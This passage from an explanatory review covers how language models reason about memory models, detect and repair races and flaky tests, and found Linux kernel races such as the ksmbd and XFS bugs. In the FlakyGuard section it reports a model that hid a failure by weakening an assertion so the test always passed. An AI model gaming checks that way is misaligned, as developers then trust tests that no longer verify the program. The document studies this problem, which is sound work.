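The result is also impossible under *total store order* (TSO), the x86 rule that each processor's writes leave its queue in order. *Partial store order* (PSO) allows it because writes to different variables can leave the queue out of order. Thread 1's write to y can reach memory first, followed by both of thread 2's writes and then thread 1's write to x, so the program ends with x = 2 and y = 3.

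GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 both described the rules of TSO and PSO correctly but then answered that the result was impossible. Mistral argued that if x is 2 then y must be 1, because thread 1 writes y after x. That holds only if the writes take effect in order, which PSO doesn't guarantee. GPT-4 correctly answered that the result was possible but didn't give a sequence of steps that leads to it.

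The models often gave the right verdict but a wrong explanation. Of the 25 tests, 14 can reach the forbidden state under relaxed rules. GPT-4 identified all 14, but Jain and Purandare fully accepted its explanation for only two of them. GPT-4 also predicted a failure in more than half of the 11 tests that can't fail. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 14 of the 25 tests, the same score as answering "it can fail" every time.

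These detailed answers come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and neither version of the study covers the models of late 2026. A model that can use tools doesn't need to answer such questions by reading alone. It could run the model checker Nidhugg, which Jain and Purandare used to get the correct answers. This works well for programs of a few dozen lines, but larger programs may have too many states to explore, and careful reading would be more valuable there.

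### Training a model to predict a race detector

Smaller models can learn to read for races if somebody trains them on what a race detector finds. Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, call the result a *parallel-code world model*, meaning a model that predicts from the source what a tool would report if someone ran the program. They built it as follows:

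1. GPT-4o wrote programming problems in ten subject areas, along with code to run the solutions.
2. Four openly available models wrote varied solutions in OpenMP, a system for dividing work among threads in languages such as C++.
3. ThreadSanitizer ran each solution and recorded any data races.
4. A "teacher" model received the code and ThreadSanitizer's result and wrote out reasoning that led from one to the other.
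5. The researchers trained several models on about 27,000 such examples to produce both the reasoning and the result from the code alone.

They then asked the trained models whether programs from DataRaceBench, a collection of about 200 small OpenMP programs, contained a race. The table shows accuracy with the better of two teachers:

| Model | Before training | Trained on results only | Trained on reasoning and results |
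|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.4% | 70.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 67.1% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64.3% | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 64.2% | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement for the Qwen models came from training on the reasoning. Training on results alone barely improved the 7B model, while adding the reasoning raised its accuracy by more than eight points. The best of these models still gives the wrong answer for a quarter of the programs.

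The predictions also helped other models repair races. Singh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B one attempt at fixing each program, then checked for remaining races with ThreadSanitizer. ThreadSanitizer found none in 73.8% of programs when Llama relied on its own analysis, 75.8% when it had feedback from the trained 7B model, and 80.8% when it had feedback from the 32B model. Telling Llama the true races gave a slightly lower figure, 79.4%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the trained model's feedback does better because it also explains how the race comes about. Gemma-3-27B showed the same pattern, rising from 63.9% with its own analysis to 73.0%. Commercial models gained little from any feedback, including the true answers, so the method may matter most to people who have to use small models.

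A world model trained on ThreadSanitizer's results learns to miss the races that ThreadSanitizer misses. If a race didn't show up in the recorded run, the model learns from that example that similar code is safe. When a program can run, ThreadSanitizer itself is the better choice. Singh and colleagues mainly have other situations in mind, such as unfinished code or tools that are hard to set up.

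### Reasoning or recall?

Most of these scores come from SV-COMP and DataRaceBench, which have been public for years, so a model may have seen the programs and their answers during training. *Mizzle* (2026) describes an agent that had to find bugs, some of them in DataRaceBench programs, and prove that they were real. It succeeded in every run, but the researchers decline to treat this as evidence of how well models find unknown bugs, partly because the benchmark may have leaked into the training data.

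The best evidence on this point comes from a neighbouring question. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave models 2,328 SV-COMP tasks that ask whether a program always finishes or can run forever. Under the competition's scoring rules, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close behind the best specialised tool. Sultan and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that the models were simply remembering answers:

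- Changing the names of functions and variables did not affect the results.
- Models could state, in a format not available online, which inputs make a program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude got this right 87% of the time on the first try.
- Scores fell as programs got longer.
- GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did much worse than the others.

The new format is the most persuasive evidence, since a model could not have copied those answers. Renaming is also good evidence, though it leaves a program's structure intact, and a model might recognise that structure. The other two prove little, because long programs are also harder to memorise and GPT-4o is an older model that differs from the others in many ways.

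GPT-5's mistakes also hint that it was reasoning about the code rather than only recalling published answers. They were concentrated in multi-threaded programs, and it made almost none on loops, arrays and recursion. Every published answer is a single yes or no, so the answers for multi-threaded programs would not obviously be harder to recall, but the programs are harder to reason about.

Recall could explain even less of the scores on *DRPBench*. SV-COMP publishes a verdict for each program, but the researchers marked the variables and lines involved in each race by hand, so a model that remembered a verdict would still have to find the race. The scores probably reflect real reading of the code, helped to some unknown extent by familiarity with the programs. Future models may also have seen the new annotations, so only tests on new programs can show how much familiarity matters.

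A model can give the right answer without a valid reason for it. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, it produced a valid proof only 41% of the time. Most of the rejected proofs were formatted correctly, but their content was wrong.

Asking a model the same question several times can filter out some guesses, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Sultan and colleagues took ten answers to each question and counted the result as "unknown" unless all ten agreed. Under the competition's rules, a right answer earns at most 2 points, wrongly saying that a program can run forever loses 16, and wrongly saying that it always finishes loses 32. The unanimity rule raised Qwen3-32B's total score from 225 to 2,895, although 23% of its answers became "unknown". GPT-5's score improved the least, because its answers already agreed in 97% of cases.

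### Async code and Go channels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from threaded C and C++ code. *DRPBench* and DataRaceBench count only data races, so a model would get no credit for finding the error in the JavaScript deposit function, which runs on one thread. There seems to be no comparable benchmark of language models on asynchronous code.

Such a benchmark would have to cover each language separately. *A Design Space Exploration of Async/Await* (2026) shows that the same short pattern behaves differently across seven modern languages and runtimes, although the keywords look alike. A model that applied JavaScript's rules to Python or Rust could get the order of events wrong even if it read every line correctly.

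Conventional analysis tools are beginning to cover Python. *AegisAsync* (2026) describes one that simulates the order of events in asynchronous programs, including what happens when one task cancels another. It reported 910 possible bugs in 2,500 package versions, and the researchers confirmed 457 by reading the source, a precision of 50%. Its recall is unknown because there is no full list of the bugs in those packages. For Java, *ConFL* (2026) uses language models to locate known concurrency bugs, including some in systems that rely heavily on asynchronous code. It tracks which threads use which shared resources, but not the happens-before relation.

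In Go, tasks often communicate by sending messages through *channels*, and a task waiting for a message that is never sent stays stuck forever. *When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) cites an earlier study of 171 real Go bugs, in which message passing caused as many of these blockages as shared memory did. Hapuarachchi's experiment used 54 small programs, each reduced from a real bug in software such as Kubernetes. A model received the source code, up to ten recent events and the state of every task, and had to predict the next kind of event, such as a task starting to run or getting blocked.

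Gemini 3.5 Flash predicted the correct event about 35% of the time, and always guessing the most common event is right 35.5% of the time. A smaller model trained on such predictions didn't clearly do better than that guess either.

Even a perfect predictor could reach only 58.9%, because the same program can continue in different ways from the same point. Hapuarachchi ran a larger set of programs about 100 times each and found that the next event varied at all 444 points examined. A low score on this task therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at finding bugs, which requires working out whether a bad order is possible rather than guessing which order comes next.

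DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench* (2026), still under development in July 2026, should test that skill more directly. Agents will have to find, trigger and repair about 200 real concurrency bugs in four languages.

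## Can models find rare races in large real systems?

Models have found races in the Linux kernel that people and conventional tools had missed for years, including one that dated from 2017. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, while many of the benchmark programs researchers use to test models fit on a page or two. But models have also failed to find races in code that contained them, so a search that finds none is weak evidence that the code is free of races.

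### A logoff in the middle of a request

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, described a race that OpenAI's model o3 had found in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public list of security flaws.) Heelan was testing the model on a different ksmbd bug that he had already found by hand. o3 received source code and a prompt asking for *use-after-free* bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it back to the system. It had no tools and could not run anything.

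The known bug was in the login code and needed no unlucky timing. Each test consisted of 100 runs:

| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the known bug |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 0 |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 |

The 3,300 lines covered one SMB command and the functions it calls, to the depth needed to understand this bug. Someone looking for unknown bugs can't choose the depth that way. The 12,000 lines covered all the commands, which is closer to a real search, and there o3 almost stopped finding the bug.

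While reading the reports from the larger test, Heelan came across a bug that was new to him, and this one was a race. SMB lets two network connections share a session. The server counts the requests that are using a session, so that it won't free the session too early, but it doesn't count uses of the user object inside it. The following can then happen:

| Step | Connection 1 | Connection 2 |
|---|---|---|
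| 1 | | starts a write request |
| 2 | receives a logoff and waits for its own requests to finish | |
| 3 | frees the user object | |
| 4 | | reads the user object, which is no longer there |
| 5 | clears the pointer to the user object | |

The logoff code does wait for unfinished requests, but only for those on its own connection.

The discovery also showed Heelan that his proposed fix for the first bug, clearing the pointer straight after freeing the object, was insufficient. The logoff code already did this, but another connection can still read the pointer between steps 3 and 5 in the table. Heelan had relied on shared sessions to reach an earlier ksmbd bug but overlooked them here. Some of o3's reports on the first bug contained the same mistake, while others included a warning that clearing the pointer was not enough.

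Heelan doubted he would have read those reports carefully enough to notice, because there were about 50 poor reports for every good one. A commenter on the post also objected that the new bug closely resembled the old one. Both involve freeing the same object, so this was a favourable place to look, but the server did have the race and nobody had told o3 about it.

### A block number that went out of date

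The XFS filesystem, which several major versions of Linux use by default, contained a race from February 2017 until July 2026. *RefluXFS* (2026) describes how the security company Qualys found it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected partners. The researchers asked the model for a bug similar to Dirty COW, a famous race in how Linux copies memory.

The first searches found nothing. The researchers then narrowed the model's search, first to race conditions, then to the kernel's main memory and filesystem directories, and finally to the individual filesystems. After several rounds, the model reported the XFS race and wrote a program to demonstrate it. According to the blog version of Qualys' *RefluXFS*, people then reviewed the model's reasoning, reproduced the result, checked every technical claim and corrected the advisory the model had drafted.

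The race involves a feature that copies a file without copying its data. The original and the copy both point to the same block on the disk, and XFS keeps a count of the files that use each block. When a program later writes to the copy, XFS is supposed to give the copy a block of its own first. Call the shared block X, and suppose that two writes to the copy overlap:

| Step | Write 1 | Write 2 | Copy's block | Files using X |
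|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes a lock and reads that the copy uses X | | X | 2 |
| 2 | releases the lock | | X | 2 |
| 3 | | stores its data in a new block, Y, and points the copy to Y | Y | 1 |
| 4 | retakes the lock and reads that one file uses X | | Y | 1 |
| 5 | writes its data to X | | Y | 1 |

The count at step 4 is correct, but the one file still using X is the original. The kernel treats X as the copy's private block, so step 5 overwrites the original. A user could therefore change a file they only had permission to read.

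Write 1 releases the lock because it may have to wait for space in the filesystem's log, and doing so with the lock held could cause a deadlock. The programmers evidently knew that things could change during the wait, because the code checks the count again afterwards, but it uses the block number it read before the wait. Two functions had the same flaw. The slow Enactor in the DynamoDB outage likewise acted on an outdated check. Google's *xfs*, a version of the maintainers' fix for Google's own Linux system, reads the block number again if a counter shows that something changed while the lock was free.

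Ordinary testing was unlikely to expose this race. The bad write causes no crash and leaves no message in the kernel's log. The reads in the table happen under a lock, so the error seems to be, like the bank transfer, a race condition without a data race for a detector to report. A test would have had to make two writes to a copy overlap in exactly this way, then check whether the original had changed.

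Qualys doesn't report the number of runs or false reports, so a hit rate can't be calculated from this case. People also supplied a good deal of the direction. Like Dirty COW, this bug is a race in copy-on-write code. Qualys, which worked with Anthropic, writes that "direction, not capability, was the constraint". The first searches found nothing, which fits that view but doesn't show whether more runs of the original prompt would also have worked.

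### Why a low hit rate can be good enough

Replying to the commenter, Heelan compared a language model to a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Fuzzers are useful even though most of their inputs find nothing. Heelan argued that it likewise doesn't matter if 99% of a model's reports are nonsense, as long as something can check them automatically.

If a run costs c and finds a particular bug with probability p, finding that bug costs c/p on average. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or less than $20 each, and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run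 would succeed. At $20 a run, a bug that one run in a hundred finds would cost about $2,000 to find, plus the cost of checking.

They concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to check. AddressSanitizer, a detector that watches how a running program uses memory, reports an error when a real bug of this kind occurs and reports nothing when the bug the model described doesn't exist. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 reports about the Firefox browser, and all of them proved correct. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) states the same approach as a rule: "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution".

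Without an automatic check, people have to check each report themselves. If reading a report takes an hour, Heelan's ratio means they spend about 51 hours for each real bug. That may be worth it for a serious flaw in the kernel, but few teams would accept it for everyday code review. Kernel maintainers already describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by security reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The system in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) has a second group of agents argue for and against each finding. This can remove weak reports with little human effort, but agents that share a misunderstanding may agree on a wrong answer.

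Races are harder to confirm than most bugs because a memory detector reports an error only when the bad schedule occurs. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 100 known kernel vulnerabilities when given the fixes. They reproduced more than half, but race conditions remained particularly difficult. A demonstration of a rare race may need thousands of attempts to trigger it once, so a system that discards every report it can't reproduce will tend to discard the rarest races.

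A good report makes a race easier to confirm by identifying where the unlucky switch has to happen. The tester can then add a delay there in a test version of the program, as Wu and colleagues did with the FlashMLA kernel. In the XFS race, the switch has to happen between releasing the lock and retaking it.

A search can also start from a crash. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports about 200 distinct kernel crashes that researchers found with the help of language models. One came from code that sends a network packet through several connections at once. It sends duplicates through all but the last connection, which gets the original. If the list of connections changes during the loop, two connections can each appear to be last, and the code uses the original again after freeing it. Fuzzers normally keep inputs that reach new code, but here no new code runs until the race occurs,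 so this method doesn't guide them toward it. After a fuzzing run crashed, an agent read the crash report, proposed the race as the cause and wrote a program that confirmed it.

People still contribute a lot to some of these finds. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, describes a race in the code that schedules outgoing network packets, where different functions used different locks to protect the same structure. The researcher who found it writes in STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) that AI sped up the discovery but had "clear blind spots" and that human judgement remained crucial.

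### Counts from larger searches

Counts of true and false reports are available for some later searches, but none separates races from other bugs. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) used Llama 4 to search nearly 149,000 places in the kernel for violations of 135 coding rules, and the researchers checked a random sample of the reports by hand. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger effort from October 2026, in which agents searched the kernel for flaws that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the intermediate figures for that effort.

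| Search | Reports | Confirmed | Method of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan, o3 on ksmbd | about 50 poor ones per good one | about 2% | A person read them |
| *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* | 400 sampled | 246 (62%) | People read them |
| Radar Digital on OpenAI's October run | 2,308 | 1,724 (75%) | Agents reproduced the flaw |
| Carlini and colleagues, Firefox | 112 | 112 (100%) | Memory-error detector |

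The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the searches counted reports at different stages. The 2,308 were candidates that the system had not yet tested, whereas Anthropic sent Firefox only its finished reports. The 246 also include rule violations that can do no harm in practice. Some of the 584 candidates that OpenAI's agents failed to reproduce could be real races that never occurred during the attempts.

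### What an empty search proves

A confirmed report proves that a bug exists, even if the model was wrong in every other run, but a search that finds nothing would rule out bugs only if the model could be relied on to find them all.

In Heelan's smaller test, o3 answered that there was no bug in about 66 of 100 runs on code that had one. His prompt had urged it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. If a reviewer thinks some code is equally likely to have a bug like this or to have none, and o3 always recognises sound code (a generous assumption), one "no bug" answer lowers the probability of a bug only from 50% to 40%.

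Repeating the search, like repeating a test, helps if each run has some chance of finding the bug. But that chance is unknown for a bug nobody has found, and it may be close to zero for a given model and prompt. If Qualys had stopped after its first searches, it would have had a clean result for a kernel that contained the XFS race.

A model that finds one race may still miss others nearby. A single change in 2023 introduced two races into epoll, a kernel feature that lets a program wait for activity on many files and connections at once. Mythos Preview found one of them. Chung announced the other in *Bad Epoll*, a post from a research group at Seoul National University. The epoll code is about 2,500 lines long, less than Heelan gave o3 in the smaller test.

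OSV's *CVE-2026-46242* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains the missed race. While removing a file from epoll's records, one thread clears a pointer in the file and then briefly keeps using the file. If a second thread closes the file during that time, it can take a shortcut and may free memory that the first thread still needs.

Schaumann (2026), in *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*, relays a longer account by Chung, who suggests two reasons why the model missed the second race. The window is only about six instructions wide, so the schedule is hard to imagine. And once the first race is gone, the second usually doesn't trigger the kernel's memory-error detector, so the model may have had too little evidence to report it. Chung acknowledges that both reasons are guesses, and doesn't say how often Mythos Preview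 examined this code or with what instructions. One race found out of two is far too small a sample to estimate how many the model misses in general.

In July 2026, OpenAI searched the kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol and found 166 flaws that let a user take full control. Its October search, with a newer model, found 948, at least 782 of which were not on July's list. Some of these may have entered the kernel in between, but kernel bugs last about two years on average before a fix, by Gong and colleagues' count, so the July search probably missed most of them. The October search also cost more than twice as much ($1.21 million against $513,690), so the increase can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

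Comparing two independent searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many races both missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one search confirms 40 races and the other confirms 30, with 10 in common. The second search found a quarter of the first one's races, so if it also found a quarter of all races, there are about 120. Together the searches found 60, so both missed about 60. If some races are hard for both searches to find, as one with a six-instruction window might be, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

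A model checker doesn't need such an estimate, because it can finish its search and report that no violation exists within its bounds. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), which combines a model checker with AI agents, notes that a language model auditing on its own can't give such a verdict.

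## Can models repair races and flaky tests, or do they hide them?

Models do both. Two repair systems at Uber, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, wrote patches for about half of the data races and flaky tests that they could reproduce, and developers merged many of those patches. But a model can also hide a failure by changing a test's timing or weakening the test's checks. Such a patch usually passes the standard check, which is to rerun the tests.

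A repair is harder to judge than a bug report, because passing runs may only mean that the schedule that triggers the bug has become rarer. This happened after six of the Mozilla patches that Lu and colleagues studied.

### One repair and three ways to hide a failure

Here is a test for the JavaScript deposit function, which pauses to write a log entry before it updates the balance:

```
test("a deposit reaches the account", async () => {
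  balance = 100;
  deposit(50);              // finishes some time after the log entry
  await sleep(100);         // 100 milliseconds: usually long enough
  expect(balance).toBe(150);
});
```

Suppose the log entry takes too long once in 200 runs, and the test then fails. The proper repair is to replace the two middle lines with `await deposit(50)`, so that the test waits for the deposit however long it takes. A developer could also easily stop the failures, or nearly stop them, by lengthening the sleep to a second, accepting any balance of at least 100, or rerunning the test up to twice whenever it fails. With two reruns, the test fails only if three runs in a row fail, about once in eight million times if the runs are independent.

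Rerunning the test is a poor way to tell these changes apart. A test that fails once in 200 runs has a 61% chance of passing 100 runs in a row with no change at all (0.995^100). By the 3/p rule, a developer needs about 600 clean runs for 95% confidence that the test now fails less than once in 200 runs. Even 600 clean runs do little to distinguish a real fix from a longer sleep that makes failures a hundred times rarer, because with that sleep the test still has a 97% chance of passing all 600.

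Two other checks are more informative. A developer can add a three-second delay to the log entry, much as Wu and colleagues added one to the FlashMLA kernel, so that the bad schedule occurs on every run. They can also break the program on purpose, for example by deleting the line that updates the balance, and see whether the test fails.

| Change to the test | 600 ordinary runs | With the three-second delay | With the balance update deleted |
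|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very likely fails at least once | Fails | Fails |
| `await deposit(50)` | Passes | Passes | Fails, as it should |
| Sleep for a second | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Up to two reruns | Almost certainly passes | Fails | Fails |
| Accept any balance of at least 100 | Passes | Passes | Passes, which is wrong |

Making a test wait properly is not always the right repair. Suppose a test makes two deposits at once and the balance sometimes comes out too low. Making the test wait for the first deposit before starting the second would stop the failures, but customers would still lose money, because the fault is in the deposit function, which reads the balance before it pauses and should read it afterwards. Nobody can tell whether such an edit repairs the fault or hides it without knowing where the fault is.

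### Data races at Uber

Uber's daily tests find 5 to 15 new data races a day, and a race used to take 11 days to fix on average. (The company has since begun to block code changes that show a new race, which it had earlier decided against.) *DR.FIX* describes a system that writes the repairs. It works like this:

1. It reads the race detector's report and collects the code where a fix might go: the functions that touch the shared memory, the test that exposed the race, and the last function that ran before the two tasks split.
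2. It reduces this code to a skeleton, which keeps the shared variables, the statements that start or synchronise tasks, and the loops and conditions around them.
3. It searches 272 races that Uber's experts fixed in the past for the one with the most similar skeleton.
4. It gives a language model the new code, the old race and the old fix, and asks for a patch. It also tries without an example.
5. It runs every test in the changed packages 1,000 times with the race detector on. If the race reappears or a test fails, it tries another place or a larger piece of code.
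6. It sends a patch that passes to the developers responsible for the code.

The skeleton matters because two functions can share much of their business vocabulary without having the same kind of race. In an experiment with GPT-4o on 403 past races, the system fixed 47% without examples, 50% with examples chosen by ordinary text similarity, and 66% with examples chosen by skeleton. A newer model, o1-preview, fixed 73% with examples chosen by skeleton. These rates count any patch that passed the 1,000 runs as a fix, and people only spot-checked the patches.

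Uber used the system on live code, and developers reviewed its patches. Over 18 months, it wrote patches for 224 of 404 reproducible races (55%). Developers accepted 193 of the patches (86%), covering 48% of the races. The system took 13 minutes on average to write a patch, and the races it fixed were closed in three days instead of 11.

That comparison probably makes the system look better than it is, because the system produced nothing for many of the hardest races, such as those that needed changes to more than two files. The 11 days also measure how long a race stayed open, not how long anyone worked on it. Two thirds of the 21 developers who answered a survey thought a patch had saved them a day at most.

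Many of the accepted patches add no lock. In the most common kind of race, 41% of the total, a background task accidentally shares a variable with the function that started it. In Go, the repair can be a single character, because `err = f()` writes to the shared variable, while `err := f()` creates a new one that belongs to the task.

Another patch shows how a plausible repair could have hidden the cause. In simplified form, the code was:

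```
for i := 0; i < 100; i++ {
    go func() {
        wg.Add(1)          // register this task
        defer wg.Done()    // sign off when it ends
        addToTable(i)      // takes the table's lock
    }()
}
wg.Wait()                  // wait until all registered tasks sign off
printTable()               // reads the table without the lock
```

If the main function reaches `wg.Wait()` before some tasks have registered, it continues while those tasks are still adding entries to the table. The detector reports a data race on the table. The system moved `wg.Add(1)` in front of `go`, so that every task registers before it starts. The obvious response, taking the table's lock in `printTable`, would end the data race, but the program could still print an incomplete table.

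Developers rejected 31 patches. Some were hard to read, some made a local fix where the developers preferred to reorganise the code, and some were wrong even though they had passed the tests. *DR.FIX* calls a clean result from the 1,000 runs "necessary, but not a sufficient condition". By the 3/p rule, a clean result rules out only races that the detector would report on more than about 0.3% of runs. It is also little evidence that the program still does its job if the tests don't check that.

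### Choosing what the model reads

A model repairs more bugs when it doesn't have to read irrelevant code. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ConFixAgent, which selects code by working out which memory accesses could happen in either order. It derives a happens-before graph from the source code, without running the program. It keeps a method if the method accesses memory that another thread also accesses, at least one of the two accesses is a write, and the graph doesn't fix their order. It also keeps methods that could deadlock, methods that start or stop threads, and methods that call any of these.

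The graph ignores locks, although a race detector would have to account for them. In the bank transfer, a lock protects every access, so a filter that treated locked accesses as safe might discard the faulty function. ConFixAgent keeps the function because a lock that covers too few steps may itself be the bug.

ConFixAgent first uses the model checker Java PathFinder to make the program fail. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a patch and PathFinder checks it, for up to five attempts. The researchers ran each patched program another 100 times under random schedules and also read the patches. ConFixAgent repaired 29 of 33 ordinary concurrency bugs but only 4 of 10 deadlocks. Over five repetitions of the experiment, it repaired an average of 76% of the bugs, compared with 40% for SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent using GPT-4.

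Filtering the code accounted for 14 percentage points of that success rate, eight of which came from simply removing comments and unused code. GPT-4 Turbo repaired 62% of the bugs when it read the whole program, 65% without the comments, 70% when code that the program never calls was also removed, and 76% after the happens-before filter.

These programs are much easier than Uber's code. Of the 43, 36 have fewer than 300 lines. The programs also come from benchmark collections that have been public for years, so the model may have seen some of the repairs in training.

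In the same experiment, 5.4% of the patches that passed PathFinder were wrong. In 2.3%, the bug was still there but PathFinder had failed to trigger it. In the other 3.1%, the model had changed what the program does, which PathFinder can't detect without assertions.

The measured success rate of repairs depends heavily on the check used to decide whether a bug is fixed. HIPPODROME, an older tool that uses no language model, adds locks until a static analyser reports no more data races. By that measure it fixed all 33 of the ordinary bugs, but it stopped the actual failure in only 21, because the races it removed were often not the cause. Its successful repairs added 8.4 locks on average, compared with 2 for ConFixAgent. Another older tool, PFIX, correctly identified the accesses behind one bug but introduced a deadlock while repairing it. Singh and colleagues also counted a race as fixed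 when ThreadSanitizer stopped reporting it, so their success rates with world-model feedback may include some repairs that removed the reported race but not the failure.

### What makes tests flaky

A flaky test needs a repair that fits its cause. A longer timeout doesn't fix a race condition, and a lock doesn't help a test that fails because of data another test left behind (Hoque and Ahmed, *NeuroFlake*, 2026).

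Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025), in *FlakyGuard*, describe Uber's repair system for flaky tests and sort its 197 accepted repairs by cause:

| Cause | Accepted repairs | What goes wrong | A repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random schedule | 72 | The result depends on which task runs first, or the test doesn't wait for background work | Wait for the right event |
| Unordered collection | 65 | The test expects items in an order that the language doesn't guarantee | Sort the items, or compare them in any order |
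| Different timestamps | 24 | The test and the program each read the clock and get different times | Use a fixed time |
| Shared state | 16 | Tests running in parallel change the same setting, file or database | Give each test its own copy |
| Dependence on the current time | 13 | A time limit passes, or doesn't, while the test is running | Control the clock |
| Other | 7 | For example, too few random samples | Depends on the case |

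Within the first group, about 42% of the tests failed to wait properly for an asynchronous operation. Another 45% involved Go's `select` statement, which picks at random when several messages are ready. The remaining 13% were atomicity violations.

### Repairing the test or weakening it

FlakyGuard runs a test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and records which functions call one another on a failing run. A language model then follows the calls that seem relevant, so that the final request includes the test and a few important functions from the program. FlakyGuard runs each patched test another 1,000 times and sends it to a developer if every run passes.

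In six months it worked on 1,115 flaky tests. It reproduced the failure in 798 and wrote passing patches for 380 of those (47.6%). Developers accepted 197 of these patches (51.8%), so fewer than one in five of the original tests got an accepted repair. The failures it did not reproduce probably include many of the rarest ones, which 1,000 runs would usually miss.

In one of these tests, a model hid the problem when it was given only the test code and fixed it when it was given more of the program. The program started a background task, four calls deep, that was supposed to update a record. The test replaced the real update function with a *mock*, a stand-in that records whether the program has called it, and required exactly one call. Sometimes the test ended before the task made that call, so it failed. Given only the test code, the model first tried removing the mock, but that version didn't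 pass. It then changed "exactly once" to "at most once". The test never failed again, but it would also have passed if the program had stopped updating records. When the model was given the code for the background task, it made the test wait for the update.

FlakyGuard's validation could not have caught the weaker version, because it would pass every time, whether run 1,000 times or a million. Developers at Uber said they don't want such changes. But they accepted a FlakyGuard repair that lengthened a timer from one millisecond to 200, so that a "stop" signal would arrive before the timer went off. The test can fail again if the machine stalls for more than 200 milliseconds. Another FlakyGuard patch has the same weakness: it moved a start time by one second to allow for time passing during the test.

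Repeated attempts also weaken the check, because each new patch is another chance to pass by luck. FlakyGuard can try up to 18 patches for each test. If a test fails once in 200 runs, a patch that does nothing has a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of 18 such patches passes is 11%. If the test fails once in 1,000 runs, those chances rise to 37% and almost 100%. These are worst cases, since real patches are usually better than nothing.

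FlakyGuard is allowed to edit only the test. This is sensible when the test is at fault, as it often is. But when the test fails because of a real race in the program, as in some of the cases Luo and colleagues examined, any change to the test that stops the failure leaves the race in place. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 accepted repairs left a race in place.

Developers rejected the other 183 patches, many because they ignored Uber's own helper functions, and some because they were too long or came after somebody had already fixed the test. A few removed assertions or added irrelevant ones. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show how often the model hid a failure, and neither does the acceptance rate, given the lengthened timer.

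The explanations that come with patches also deserve some suspicion. All 19 developers who answered a survey found FlakyGuard's explanations useful, but when the researchers examined failed attempts by o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found several plausible explanations that named the wrong cause.

### Can a model recognise a flaky test by reading it?

Models are bad at identifying flaky tests from source code alone, which would save thousands of reruns if it worked. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder to label tests from two public collections. The best Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to guessing, were 0.27 on one collection and 0.17 on the other. The second collection is more realistic because only 3% of its tests are flaky. On that collection, the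 best model found about half of the flaky tests, but nine out of ten tests it flagged were not flaky.

Often the cause of a flaky failure isn't visible in the test itself. One test failed because a function it called changed a counter, but neither the counter's starting value nor the change appeared in the test. Two reviewers rated 50 flaky tests, and in about a quarter of their ratings they thought a Java developer would be very unlikely to recognise the problem from the test alone. They found it easier to spot a test that relied on the order of an unordered collection.

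Earlier classifiers had much higher reported scores, some above 90%, but a classifier can reach such a score without learning anything useful. In the first collection, 85% of the tests are flaky, so labelling every test "flaky" gives an F1 of 92%. Berndt and colleagues found a published classifier that did this on one project. On another project, checking only for the one line that had fixed most of the tests would have scored 96%.

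Hoque and Ahmed trained a smaller model to name the cause of flakiness as well. It reached an F1 of 69.3%, compared with 65.8% for the previous best. Renaming variables or adding code that never runs lowered existing classifiers' scores by 8 to 18 points and the new model's by 4 to 7. Neither change affects whether a test is flaky, so all of these classifiers rely partly on superficial clues.

### Tests that models write

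Models also add new flaky tests. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large extend the test files of four database systems, then ran every test 30 times. The figures for the two models cover new tests that passed:

| Database | Flaky existing tests | Flaky tests by GPT-4o | Flaky tests by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
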